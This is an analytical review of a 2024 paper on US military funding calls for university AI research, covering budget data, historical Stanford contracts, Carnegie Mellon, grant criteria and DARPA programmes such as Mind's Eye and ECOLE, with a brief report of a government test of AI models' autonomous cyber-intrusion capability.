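# Military Funding of University AI Research: "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman

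## Pentagon money in university AI research before 2024

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) is a major funder of artificial intelligence (AI) research at American universities. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the department's public calls for funding applications. David Gray Widder wrote the paper at Cornell University's Digital Life Initiative, Sireesh Gururaja at Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science, and Lucy Suchman at Lancaster University's sociology department. They claim that funders and academics each draw the other into their own aims, which they call "mutual enlistment", and that the label "basic research" shelters academics from the moral questions that military uses of their work would raise. Gururaja and Widder had already co-written a 2023 study of how a change in Pentagon funding habits altered research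 on language processing, and Suchman had published critiques of military automation.

The Pentagon is a secondary source of federal research money for universities overall, but the largest source in computer science. In fiscal year 2024, universities spent $64.6 billion of federal money on research and development. The Pentagon supplied $10.2 billion of it and the health department $35.5 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. In computer science, the Pentagon supplied $1.15 billion of the $2.6 billion in federal money, while the National Science Foundation, the largest civilian source, supplied $910 million.

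### From call to grant

A Pentagon research grant usually starts with a solicitation, or call, in which an agency publicly describes research it hopes to fund and invites proposals. Agencies post their calls on grants.gov, a government website. Many are Broad Agency Announcements, which set out general aims and leave the methods to applicants. A professor writes a proposal, sometimes after sending a short outline called a white paper, and the university approves it and sends it to the agency. If reviewers like the proposal and the agency has the money, the university receives the grant and administers it for the professor.

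Scientific quality alone has not been enough to win military funding. *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, a 1974 *Science* article by Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers, describes the review process as officials explained it to them in 1971. The National Academy of Sciences–National Research Council selected referees from outside the military to assess a proposal's scientific merit, while scientists at a military laboratory assessed whether the work would help with the systems they were building. Either group could veto a proposal. Widder and colleagues point to wording in recent calls for proposals which implies that fit with defence priorities will still affect a proposal's ranking.

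"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" examines three programmes that the Pentagon classed as basic research. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) paid teams of university researchers, mostly in science and engineering, to work on topics the Pentagon announced each year. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship funded individual professors in fields from materials science to quantum computing and AI, and its topics usually stayed the same from year to year. The Minerva Research Initiative funded social science relevant to national security policy.

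"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" also examines funding calls from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an agency with its own budget rather than a grant programme, which funds ambitious military technology projects. Some of its calls sound like ordinary computer engineering. In 2019, for example, DARPA and the NSF jointly sought energy-efficient hardware for machine learning systems that learn from a continuous stream of data. In other calls, DARPA officials state the battlefield use they have in mind.

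### Basic and applied research in the budget

The Pentagon divides its research and development budget into eight categories. Category 6.1 is basic research, which the department's financial rules define as study aimed at greater knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", though they also tie it to fields "related to long-term national security needs". Category 6.2, applied research, covers study of how to meet "a recognized and specific need", short of developing a particular system. Later categories cover prototypes and testing, and 6.7 pays for upgrades to systems that are in the field or close to it.

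These definitions appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022), a guide for members of Congress and their staff. Widder and colleagues also took their budget figures from it. In 2022 the DoD had 41.2% of federal research and development money. Basic and applied research together made up less than 10% of the DoD's share, and basic research received about a third as much as applied research.

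Those percentages are based on different totals, though. The 41.2% uses a DoD total of $65.7 billion, from which the government's budget office excludes category 6.7. The breakdown by category uses a total of $119.3 billion, which includes it. As shares of the smaller total, basic and applied research would not look as small as they do in the paper.

By fiscal 2024 the DoD's share of federal research and development had reached 50%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Some of that rise probably comes from a change in what is counted, because the official figure has included management support (category 6.6) only since fiscal 2023. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) is the best current source for the split between categories. An executive order gave the DoD the secondary name "Department of War" in September 2025.

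| | FY2025, actual | FY2026, total | FY2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | $2.68bn | $2.40bn | $2.14bn |
| Applied research (6.2) | $6.23bn | $7.94bn | $6.09bn |
| All research, development, test and evaluation | $143.3bn | $210.4bn | $343.7bn |
| Basic and applied as a share of the total | 6.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Basic as a share of applied | 43% | 30% | 35% |

Basic research's share shrinks mostly because the total grows so much. The 2026 column includes $65.5 billion from a one-off spending law of 2025, and the 2027 column is only a request, because Congress had not passed the appropriations act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it. The 2027 request for basic research is also a fifth below what the department spent on it in 2025. The Army's budget line for basic research in AI and machine learning got $17 million in 2026 and would get nothing under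 the 2027 request, although the Army may have moved some of the work to other lines.

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2022 that universities spend nearly half of the DoD's basic research budget. Half of the 2025 basic research budget would be about $1.3 billion. Universities spent $10.2 billion of Pentagon money in 2024, so most of their DoD funding must come from other categories. Johns Hopkins University alone spent $1.8 billion of the 2024 total, mainly in engineering, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

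### Did military AI spending triple, or rise sixteenfold?

Widder and colleagues write that defence spending on AI "nearly tripled" from 2022 to 2023. Their source, a *TIME* article by Henshall, also gives figures that amount to a sixteenfold rise. Both sets of numbers come from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. For its 2024 study *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues searched federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

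The money the DoD had committed to AI contracts nearly tripled, from $190 million to $557 million. The amount it might pay if every contract ran to its fullest terms rose sixteenfold, from $269 million to $4.3 billion. Most of that larger sum was hypothetical, because the newer contracts included 226 with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each, to which agencies had not yet committed any money. Those ceilings total $4.1 billion, about nine-tenths of the potential value of all the new federal AI contracts.

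Both numbers compare periods of unequal length, so neither is a yearly growth rate. Larson and colleagues compared five years of contracts, up to August 2022, with the single year that followed. A sequel, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives the periods as October 2016 to January 2022 and January 2022 to September 2023, which are also unequal. With either set of dates, the DoD's commitments per year rose by roughly nine to fifteen times, so "nearly tripled" looks like an understatement. But a keyword search also picks up changes in how officials describe their purchases. Fortune (2024) analyzed public contract awards itself and found that the value of the DoD's AI contracts had grown by just 20% from 2021 and 2022.

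These counts track contracts, not grants to universities, and the big names among the vendors are companies such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. The same is true of the $90.7 billion in potential DoD contracts that Denford and colleagues found for the period up to March 2026. The DoD supplied 47% of federal money for university computer science in fiscal 2020 and 44% in fiscal 2024. The dollar amounts may well have grown, but universities did not become dramatically more dependent on the Pentagon during the years when its AI contracts grew sharply.

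### Stanford's contracts in 1971

Dependence on the Pentagon was already controversial half a century earlier. In April 1969 antiwar students at Stanford University occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days, and by the end of the month the academic senate had effectively banned classified research from campus. According to Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, a group of graduate students then organised a course to find out what the university's military contracts were for. Glantz and Albers's *Science* article grew out of that project. By the time it appeared, Glantz was a postdoctoral fellow in cardiology and Albers was a physicist making a living as a piano tuner.

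The group examined every DoD contract active at Stanford on 9 February 1971. Of the 111 contracts, 96 paid for research and totalled $12.6 million. The other 15 were for development and totalled $1.5 million. For each project, the group paired the university's description of the work with the short statement that a Pentagon project monitor had written for the Defense Documentation Center, the military's index of research. They also asked the professors for comments and interviewed the officials who ran the programmes.

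The two descriptions often differed, with professors writing about fundamental questions and monitors about equipment. In an internal statement, the Army described one contract, for a study of disordered semiconductors, as bearing on a process crucial to night-vision devices. The lead researcher, W. Spicer, objected that no such connection existed. John Dawson, the Army Research Office's chief scientist, disagreed and told the group, "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." The Pentagon explained that its brochures did not require professors to describe military relevance, while its staff used the internal statements to screen for it.

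Glantz and Albers traced how military needs became research topics. Analysts first assessed how well soldiers performed a task, such as talking to a commander. A military laboratory or systems division then identified equipment that would address the shortfall, and a systems command worked out what technology the equipment would need, such as low-power circuits. A research office set research objectives based on the missing technology, and its staff used them to choose among proposals. The group matched all but six contracts to one of these objectives.

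The military sometimes funded research for the techniques it required rather than for its findings. The Navy supported a superconducting particle accelerator because the refrigeration it needed could lead to better radar and shipboard electronics, although most of the physics had no apparent military use.

The Pentagon received between four and ten proposals for each one it could fund, so it picked those that suited it and had no need to pressure researchers. Glantz and Albers concluded that individual projects could be objective while the funding system as a whole steered science, because the available money biased scientists' choice of what to study.

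That conclusion seems well supported about selection, but the evidence on eventual military use is weaker. The study covered one university, the military kept most of the links between research and weapons secret, and the group had to make educated guesses when matching the Army contracts. Officials also had a motive to play up relevance, because Congress had recently passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the DoD from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. However, most of the Stanford contracts predated the amendment, and the monitor of the semiconductor contract said that the statements only put existing principles into writing. Spicer was not persuaded, and later allowed that his work might conceivably help with night vision but thought it no more likely to do so than work funded by the NSF or NASA.

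### Carnegie Mellon

In their acknowledgements, Widder and colleagues thank Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, with fairly obvious irony, for the "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" that "in large part inspired this paper". They report that CMU gets 42% of its research funding from the DoD and ranks third among universities in the amount it receives. A news story on ArcaMax put the DoD's share of CMU's federal money alone at about 60% for fiscal 2024, or $214 million. The Pentagon sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, one of the university's biggest recipients of federal research funding. The institute took in $148.8 million in grants and contracts in fiscal 2024, Higher Ed Dive reported.

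CMU's 1988 policy on Pentagon money is about secrecy and places almost no limits on what researchers can work on. By default, they must be free to publish the work the money funds. Restricted work is allowed in "semi-autonomous units" outside the academic departments, and within departments by exception. In 2018, student members of the campus group SDS asked the administration how the university's work connected to the military. According to *Whose drone is this?*, a story on the Pittsburgh news site PublicSource, the students understood the answer to mean that the provost's office checked only where classified research could take place and did not consider the morality of the research.

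In its ethics debates, the School of Computer Science distinguished "weapons" from "non-weapons R&D". Widder and colleagues report that Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, was considered permissible because the university had not itself built any weapons onto it. This is a very generous test, since a university could pass it by designing all of an armed vehicle except the gun.

Opposition arose again in February 2019, when the US Army launched its AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center. The Army was putting $72 million into AI research at the university. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) reported that some students and faculty said they were disillusioned and concerned.

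Emelia Probasco, a veteran who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, told PublicSource in 2024 that the defence money universities receive is often "far removed" from weapons systems and that much of it supports health care, cybersecurity and back-office functions. One grant in the PublicSource story, for about $780,000, was for "network optimization problems", a title that could cover many military and civilian uses.

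Gururaja discloses in the paper's acknowledgements that military funding partially supports his work, though not this project.

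## What the 2024 paper argues about basic research

Widder and colleagues analyzed grant solicitations rather than the grants that followed. They started with 46,175 solicitations that Dan Bateyko had collected from grants.gov. They kept the 9,292 from the DoD, then narrowed these to PDF files, which left 7,187 documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Most of the discarded files held budgets, worksheets and similar details. They thought Word files were the riskiest to drop, because some contained real grant content, but found that these were mostly instructions or templates and often repeated what was in a PDF.

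Widder, Gururaja and Suchman used software to help choose which of the 7,187 documents to read closely. A searchable database let them look up keywords and filter the results by date or agency. They also clustered titles by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into another. This grouped titles that differed only in the year, which is how they spotted programmes that the Pentagon reissues regularly.

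They also built a topic model, which sorts text by theme. It represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities, so "artillery" might be likely under one topic and "enzyme" under another. The software infers the topics from the documents, but people decide how many it should look for and what each one is about. The authors chose 40, roughly the point where adding more topics barely improved the fit.

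Widder, Gururaja and Suchman describe their analyses as "indicative" and say they are not offering "a comprehensive survey of the corpus". In the part of the paper about basic research, they quote six calls and present only three of them as calls for basic research. These examples show that calls like these exist, but not whether they make up 5% or 95% of the Pentagon's basic research calls.

### Enlistment

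Widder and colleagues chose the word "enlistment" because it echoes military recruiting. They use it as a synonym for "enrolment", a term from the sociologist Michel Callon's 1984 article about marine biologists who tried to win over scallop fishermen in St Brieuc Bay, France. Enrolment is part of how one group gets others to accept its definition of a problem and take up the roles that go with it. In a funding call, officials define the problem, and the professors who apply accept that definition and offer to solve it.

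Widder, Gururaja and Suchman call the enlistment "mutual" because researchers also influence the military. University and company laboratories advertise what their techniques might do, and officials build military plans around those promises. The authors aim "less to attribute intent" than to trace how obstacles to military dominance become problems that AI researchers can offer to solve.

### The 2024 Vannevar Bush call

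The main example in "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" is the Office of Naval Research's *Class of 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2023). In it, officials ask in bold type for "blue sky" research that might overturn accepted theories or create new fields. They then list what the Pentagon hopes to get from the programme.

One of the five objectives is to support unclassified basic research that could be the foundation for "future revolutionary new capabilities for DoD". The other four are about people. The Pentagon wants to train students and postdocs "for the defense workforce", build long-term relationships with university researchers, acquaint them and their students with its current and future challenges, and have more technical experts to call on. Officials expect fellows and their students to join programme activities as much as possible, which may include visits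 to military laboratories. They may also encourage fellows to sit on Pentagon advisory boards. These plans are better evidence of enlistment than anything in the call about weapons, because we don't have to guess what the research will lead to.

Widder and colleagues misread one part of the call. They write that the definition of basic research is qualified by a requirement that the work be "related to long-term national security needs". Those words are part of the Pentagon's standard definition, and they describe the fields in which it funds science, not a test for each project. The fields are broad, covering the physical, engineering, environmental and life sciences.

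Widder, Gururaja and Suchman also attribute a quotation to the wrong year. They cite page 12 of the 2024 call for a sentence about brain-machine interfaces "to facilitate the integration of the warfighters and future AI agents", but it is on page 12 of the previous year's call, the Office of Naval Research's *FY23 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2022). There the sentence continues with "new forms of control of weapon systems and platforms". For 2024, officials changed "the warfighters" to "humans" and cut the words about weapons, though they still hoped that such interfaces might help warfighters recover from brain injuries.

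The mistake only slightly weakens the argument, since the 2024 call has other military passages, including one about faster simulation for the "design, analysis and manufacturing of future platforms and networks for national defense". But it is awkward for a method that relies on wording. The neuroscience section became noticeably milder in a single year while the programme and its sponsor stayed the same, so the tone of a call is weak evidence of what the Pentagon wants from the research.

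Much of the AI section could have come from a civilian agency. Officials wanted mathematics for radically new neural networks, machines with common-sense reasoning, and ways to formalise ethical rules. They also wanted to predict how large networks of autonomous machines would behave under "adversarial conditions". That sounds a lot like drone swarms, although the passage doesn't mention drones.

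The Department of Defense chose 11 fellows for the 2024 class and promised them up to $33 million, or up to $3 million each on average. Bindu Nair, the director of its Basic Research Office, called the fellowship a beacon for tenured faculty embarking on "blue sky" research.

### Artillery targeting and battlefield devices

Military uses are easier to spot in the other calls. An Army Research Office call for historically Black colleges and universities covers lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Officials suggest that lidar "could be used" for sensing over the battlefield, for example "in support of field artillery targeting".

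The Army's "Internet of Battlefield Things" would be a network of sensors, computers and other devices that largely manages itself as a mission changes. In the funding call that Widder and colleagues quote, officials want "dynamics that exceed human op-tempos", meaning operations too fast for people to match. The officials class the core work as basic research and add an "Enhanced Program" for applied research.

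An earlier notice fits the official definition of basic research even less well. In its 2016 *Internet of Battlfield [sic] Things (IoBT) Program*, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory offered about $1 million for basic research and preferred approaches that would lead to "ultimately deployable solutions". Deployable solutions are very nearly products, and basic research is by definition done without specific products in mind.

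"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" cites a Navy call for AI "for future naval applications" that puts basic and applied research in one programme, which includes training environments that test warfighters' skills. The Navy appears to make little distinction between the two, so a professor who applies can't take much comfort from the word "basic". The paper also cites an Air Force munitions call that includes autonomous target recognition. Its military purpose is obvious, so it has little bearing on whether the basic research label misleads people.

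### The argument, step by step

Widder and colleagues don't number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In calls for basic research, officials state military aims.
2. Researchers shape their proposals to fit those aims, because a good fit improves their chances, and they come to think about problems as the Pentagon does.
3. The research, and the relationships that come with it, then serve the military.
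4. So researchers can't settle the moral question by pointing out that their work is basic, though the label makes it tempting to try.

The calls contain military aims, though nobody knows how typical the quoted ones are. The claim that researchers adapt to those aims is an inference, because Widder, Gururaja and Suchman read the Pentagon's calls but did not examine proposals, awards or results. They acknowledge in a footnote that their research "could clearly be deepened" by investigating the contracts that officials went on to grant.

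### How much military relevance counts

The selection criteria help test whether fit with the Department of Defense (DoD) mission improves an applicant's chances. For the 2024 Bush fellowship, the Office of Naval Research listed scientific merit, the professor's qualifications, the proposal's potential relevance to that mission, and cost, without giving their weights. It described relevance loosely, as new approaches that might enable concepts "critical to the future success of DoD", and counted the training of students under the same heading. Officials would not invite full proposals from applicants whose outlines looked like applied research, and they ruled out "near-term tactical improvements".

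Relevance has a more definite weight in the 2024 call for the Minerva Research Initiative, the social science programme. The Department of Defense expected to make 15 grants, worth up to $25 million in total. Its two principal criteria, scientific merit and relevance to its topics, were "of equal importance" and ranked above the researchers' qualifications and the cost. It was also "particularly interested" in applications that supported the 2022 National Defense Strategy. Under these rules, a good proposal on one of the department's topics should beat an excellent proposal unrelated to them.

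The eight topics were broad, though, and included deterrence, the ending of wars, social cohesion, and adaptation to food and water shortages. A political scientist who already studied how wars end could have applied without changing the project.

The Department of War's *Research and Education Program for Historically Black Colleges and Universities* (2026), which is also open to tribal colleges, has stricter terms. It offers about $60 million for basic research, in grants of up to $2 million, and proposals "must align" with the department's research interests. Its critical technology areas include applied AI, hypersonics and "Quantum and Battlefield Information Dominance", but applicants can also choose from the research interests that the Army and Navy publish separately. Reviewers give equal weight to four main criteria:

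- scientific and technical merit
- relevance to the department's research areas and mission
- potential to build research capacity "in support of national defense"
- the lead researcher's qualifications

Scientific merit is therefore one main criterion in four, while two of the four are explicitly about defence.

Applicants must also name the relevant agency and research area at the start of the project narrative, then explain how the project aligns with the department's interests. In 1971 the Pentagon told Glantz and Albers that it did not require this of professors. The 2026 instructions are the most direct evidence that applicants shape proposals to military aims, at least on paper, because the application requires it.

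A political appointee then reviews the awards. Under a 2025 executive order on federal grants, awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", and the appointee may not routinely defer to the scientists' recommendations. The department also says it won't fund "any references to climate change", diversity and related terms. Officials had used climate change as an example of an interesting network problem in the 2024 Bush call, so a professor who borrowed their language would have had to delete it less than three years later. This pressure comes from the White House and postdates the paper.

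Military relevance clearly affects who gets the money, but whether it changes what they study is harder to establish. One applicant may redesign a project to suit the Pentagon, while another adds two paragraphs about national security to an otherwise unchanged plan, and the proposals may look much the same. Comparing what the same professors proposed to the Pentagon and to the NSF would help distinguish the two cases.

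At least one award went to researchers who publicly adopted the military's aims. In 2017 the Army Research Laboratory set up an alliance, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, to study the Internet of Battlefield Things. Its academic lead, computer science professor Tarek Abdelzaher, told the university's Siebel School that the alliance could change what people understand to be possible when "computers, sensors, data, weapons, soldiers, wearables, and media analytics" form a network. Applequist (2022), in *IoBT REIGN Alliance receives 5-year extension worth up to $25.5M*, quotes him on the "near consensus" that AI can bring "a decisive military advantage".

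If Widder and colleagues are right, enlisted academics should talk like this. But this is only one case, and researchers are especially likely to use their sponsor's language when announcing an award. It is also a poor example of the "basic research" label hiding anything, because the U.S. Army's *Battlefield internet technologies, interconnected robots focus of new Army programs* describes the work as "basic and applied research", and Abdelzaher mentioned weapons and soldiers without prompting from any critic.

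### Work they would have done anyway

Suppose a mathematician who has studied neural networks for ten years wins a Bush fellowship and carries on as before. The Pentagon hasn't steered this person's research. If most grant holders are like this, the claim that calls for proposals redirect academic work is mostly wrong, and the Pentagon merely uses the calls to find people whose interests already suit the military.

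But "would have done it anyway" can mean two things. It may mean that the mathematician would have found the money elsewhere, in which case the grant adds little to what anyone knows, and the military could have read the published results for free. Or it may mean that the mathematician wanted to do the work but couldn't have paid for students and equipment without the grant, in which case the results exist because officials thought they might be useful to defence. The second is probably more common, since professors rarely write long proposals for money they don't need.

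In both cases, the mathematician's students may tour military laboratories and the Pentagon gains an expert to call on. The claim about relationships therefore holds even if the funding did not steer the mathematician's research. Funding can also change the field without changing any mathematician's direction, because those whose interests already suit the Pentagon can hire more students than their colleagues can, so their kind of mathematics grows. Glantz and Albers reached a similar conclusion about Stanford.

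"Mutual enlistment" fits the mathematician, but it is hard to think of a grant it wouldn't fit. A professor who changes a project to suit the Pentagon counts as enlisted by it, and one who gets the grant without changing the project counts as having enlisted the Pentagon. The idea is therefore a reasonable description of how the two sides deal with each other, but a weak explanation of why some research gets done and other research doesn't.

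### Moral wiggle room

Widder and colleagues give their moral conclusion more support than it needs. "Basic" describes what researchers and funders intend when the work begins, not who will use the results, so the label can't determine whether the work is acceptable, even if no applicant has ever changed a proposal to please the Pentagon.

"Basic Research, Lethal Effects" argues that academics with DoD funding must engage with how they are implicated in "the project of US military hegemony". But someone who thinks American military strength keeps people safe could accept every quotation in the paper and feel no discomfort about the military connection.

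Widder, Gururaja and Suchman make a psychological claim about "moral wiggle room", by which they mean plausible deniability. They argue that professors who think of their work as basic can regard it as unconnected to killing. They support this with a 2023 study by Widder and Dawn Nafus of how developers see their responsibility for AI systems built from modules. University researchers may well think the same way, but we can't tell from a call for proposals what the people who answer it are thinking, and the authors did not interview or survey any grant holders for this paper. They write in the introduction only that basic research calls "may make it easier" for researchers to avoid thinking of their work as directed towards lethal ends, but they omit the "may" in the abstract.

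## How the military's calls for AI research changed, 2007 to 2023

Widder and colleagues read the MURI, Vannevar Bush and Minerva calls in date order to see how the Pentagon's view of AI changed. All three programmes cover many fields, which let the researchers compare AI's place with that of other subjects. They took the programmes to represent the Pentagon's priorities because the director of its Basic Research Office listed them first on a slide about funding for university laboratories. The listing suggests the programmes are prominent, but they may not be typical. The record is also uneven, because it includes descriptions of the Bush fellowship's topics only from 2016 onwards.

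Officials often described the AI they wanted by citing an animal's abilities. A 2009 MURI call praised primate vision for picking out detail while still taking in the surroundings, and in 2019 officials praised octopuses for learning efficiently. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman object that abilities that evolved in an animal may be impossible to reproduce in a computer. They may be right, but it is reasonable to pay researchers to find out.

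### "One small problem"

In many of these calls, officials praise a technique, name something it can't yet do, and offer money for work on the flaw. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat.

A 2011 MURI call discussed game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Officials wrote that it described "emotionless geniuses" rather than "average people with emotions", and they wanted models that could cope with deception and missing information. A 2021 call discussed reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Officials praised its "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go but doubted that it would carry over to "problems of practical interest". "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" argues that this way of writing lets officials defend past spending while steering new research towards military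 conditions.

It is also how almost everyone asks for research. Economists had been criticising game theory's perfectly rational players for decades before 2011. Skill at Go, where the rules never change and both players see the whole board, doesn't guarantee skill at anything else. Probably nobody would have found the same two passages suspicious if the NSF had published them. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman didn't compare the Pentagon's calls with civilian ones, so they can't show that the pattern is peculiar to the military.

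The caveat would look more like a rhetorical device if officials kept funding a technique whatever the research found. Someone could check this by following one flaw through ten years of calls to see whether researchers fixed it or officials gave up on the technique. "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" doesn't do this for game theory or reinforcement learning.

The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* (2025), the MURI call for fiscal 2026, includes a topic on how to build ethical principles into AI systems that work alongside people. Officials write that AI is evolving at "an extraordinary pace" and describe the challenges as "formidable". They offer an average of up to $1.5 million a year for five years.

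This fits the pattern, but the officials admit that nobody has defined ethics rigorously, that traditional ways of controlling autonomous systems may work only in trivial cases, and that the answer may need something other than current AI designs. However, they exclude bias, fairness and transparency, which "are not of interest here", and they require ethical rules that allow rapid decisions and run on compact machines. They never ask in the topic description whether some decisions should stay with people. The suspicion in "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" seems most justified here, because a researcher who answers the call has to assume that the military will use the technology.

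### Control theory, network science, AI

Widder and colleagues call a field a "durable frame" when officials describe their problems in its terms for years. In the MURI calls of the late 2000s, that frame was control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, as an autopilot does. Big data and network science replaced it around 2012. Network science studies how things connect, from power grids to friendships.

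AI was the next focus, and for a while it overlapped with networks. When officials rewrote the Bush fellowship's topics in 2021, they listed "Networks and Artificial Intelligence" first and discussed how network science could revolutionise AI. By the 2024 call, they also stressed AI's importance in applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. Minerva's lasting focus was quantitative methods. Officials called these "more consistent and reproducible" than qualitative ones in 2013, but by 2022 they accepted that numbers aren't inherently objective.

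This sequence is plausible, but it rests on the authors' reading. They could have used their topic model to measure how much of each year's text was about networks or AI, but they give no such figures. AI is also far from dominating military basic science. Only about a quarter of the 22 topic titles in the Office of Naval Research's call for fiscal 2026 suggest AI. Others concern deep ocean currents, heat-resistant materials for hypersonic flight, and the chemical signals of soil fungi, which officials hope might one day carry covert messages.

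Widder, Gururaja and Suchman also write that techniques entered the calls "shortly after their prominence in academic discourse". One of their examples is a 2024 MURI topic on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to spot it. Researchers introduced these networks in 2014, about ten years before the Pentagon's topic.

Another example comes from Minerva in 2013, when officials changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation". "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" points out that belief propagation is the name of an algorithm used in a then-popular kind of statistical model. But Minerva funded social science, where the phrase could simply mean that beliefs spread from person to person. The military surely follows academic fashion to some extent, but these two examples are poor evidence that it does so quickly.

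### The neuroscience topic

The Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic is the paper's most detailed example of AI spreading into another field. In 2016 officials wanted research on the "cognitive effectiveness and emotional resilience" of soldiers who were short of sleep and overloaded with data from their weapon systems. They also wanted brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries.

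In later calls, the military kept its concern about information overload and devoted most of the rest to AI. It now wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI, and in 2023 officials suggested it might help "make giant steps towards general AI". According to Widder and colleagues, brain-machine interfaces were now meant to connect soldiers to AI systems "rather than support their recovery from injury".

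The last part is wrong for the 2024 call, which still mentioned recovery. The general shift towards AI looks real, but it doesn't obviously make the topic more military. Keeping exhausted soldiers alert is one of the most military aims neuroscience can have, while many civilian laboratories study the brain for ideas about AI. The officials may have been following neuroscientists who had already become interested in AI. That would fit the paper's idea that influence runs both ways, but it wouldn't show that the Pentagon redirected anyone's research.

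### From "crippling fragility" to inevitability

Deep learning, the basis of most modern AI, uses many-layered networks that learn patterns from large numbers of examples. In calls from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility" and implied that it needed too much data to be "physically viable" for controlling military systems. Widder and colleagues add that several calls barred applicants from using deep learning, but they don't say which.

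From about 2020, officials wrote as if deep learning would spread regardless of its faults. In a 2020 MURI call, they argued that machine learning "improves overall effectiveness" and pointed to the "success of autonomous cars on US roads". "Basic Research, Lethal Effects" counters that no autonomous car had moved beyond trials in narrowly defined areas by then. In the same call, officials wrote that tiny changes in operating conditions could easily defeat deep learning.

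The change was less sudden than Widder, Gururaja and Suchman suggest. They write that until about 2020 the Pentagon considered deep learning "wholly unsuitable for military problems", yet they also quote a 2017 MURI call that mentions "deep learning and ensemble modeling approaches" as ways to analyse networks. The bans also weaken the "one small problem" reading, because officials who only wanted a reason to keep funding deep learning would be unlikely to have banned its use.

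Officials kept criticising deep learning after 2020. The main change was that they became more certain it would spread, which is a good reason to fund research on its flaws.

Military officials' forecasts deserve more credit than the paper gives them. In a 2021 MURI call, officials wrote that "in 10 years, many cyber tasks will be carried out by autonomous systems". Widder and colleagues rightly criticize the call for citing no evidence or source, but the prediction has held up very well.

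Halfway through the ten years, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

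*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, breaking into a hardened network takes skill, and many cyber tasks are easier.

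The 2021 officials also worried that deep learning came with few guarantees about how a system would behave. The Zero Energy test measured whether the models could break in, not whether they would stop when told to, so it doesn't address that worry. The Pentagon evidently still considers the problem unsolved, since its fiscal 2026 MURI topics include "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI".

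### Mind's Eye and ECOLE

To study battlefield uses of AI, Widder and colleagues searched DARPA's documents for "AI" and got 101 results dated from March 2010 to June 2023. They discussed those that mentioned AI or machine learning and also described an expected use in battle.

In the earliest, from March 2010, DARPA announced a programme called Mind's Eye. It wanted a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise what people were doing as well as which objects were in view. The camera was supposed to:

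- learn actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint from only a few labelled examples
- work out what was normal for a place by watching it
- take instructions and send alerts as text messages, with video clips to explain its reasoning
- infer things it hadn't seen (if a man carries a box into a building and comes out without it, the box is probably still inside)
- predict what would happen next

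A diagram illustrating prediction shows a boy carrying an object towards a soldier, and the system predicts that the boy will hand it over. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman note that in a real conflict the soldier might use lethal force against the boy.

According to UPI (2011), DARPA said it wanted unmanned systems to take over ground surveillance from Army scouts and Marines, "removing troops from harm's way". A camera alone wouldn't save much labour, because analysts would still have to watch the video, so DARPA wanted the machine to pick out what mattered.

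Eight of the 12 research teams that won contracts were from universities: Carnegie Mellon, Colorado State, MIT, Purdue, the State University of New York at Buffalo, Arizona, UC Berkeley and Southern California. A ninth came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Caltech, which runs it. SRI International, a non-profit institute, led another team, which also included the universities of Leeds and Maryland, according to Army Technology. DARPA hired iRobot and two other companies to work out how to build the software into complete systems.

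These awards show that prominent universities will take on battlefield surveillance work when the funder states the purpose plainly, as DARPA's announcement did for the camera. They are weaker evidence for the claim that academics need the word "basic" to feel comfortable with military money.

In September 2022 DARPA returned to the analysis of images and video with Environment-driven Conceptual Learning, or ECOLE, a programme for software that would learn new concepts by working with a human analyst. Widder and colleagues suggest that DARPA brought the analyst back because it had recognised the limits of the approach it imagined in 2010 for Mind's Eye. But Mind's Eye was for a camera on a vehicle, far from any analyst, while ECOLE was for people who examine images, video and documents under time pressure. DARPA therefore had an obvious reason to want a human partner in ECOLE, whatever had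 happened to Mind's Eye.

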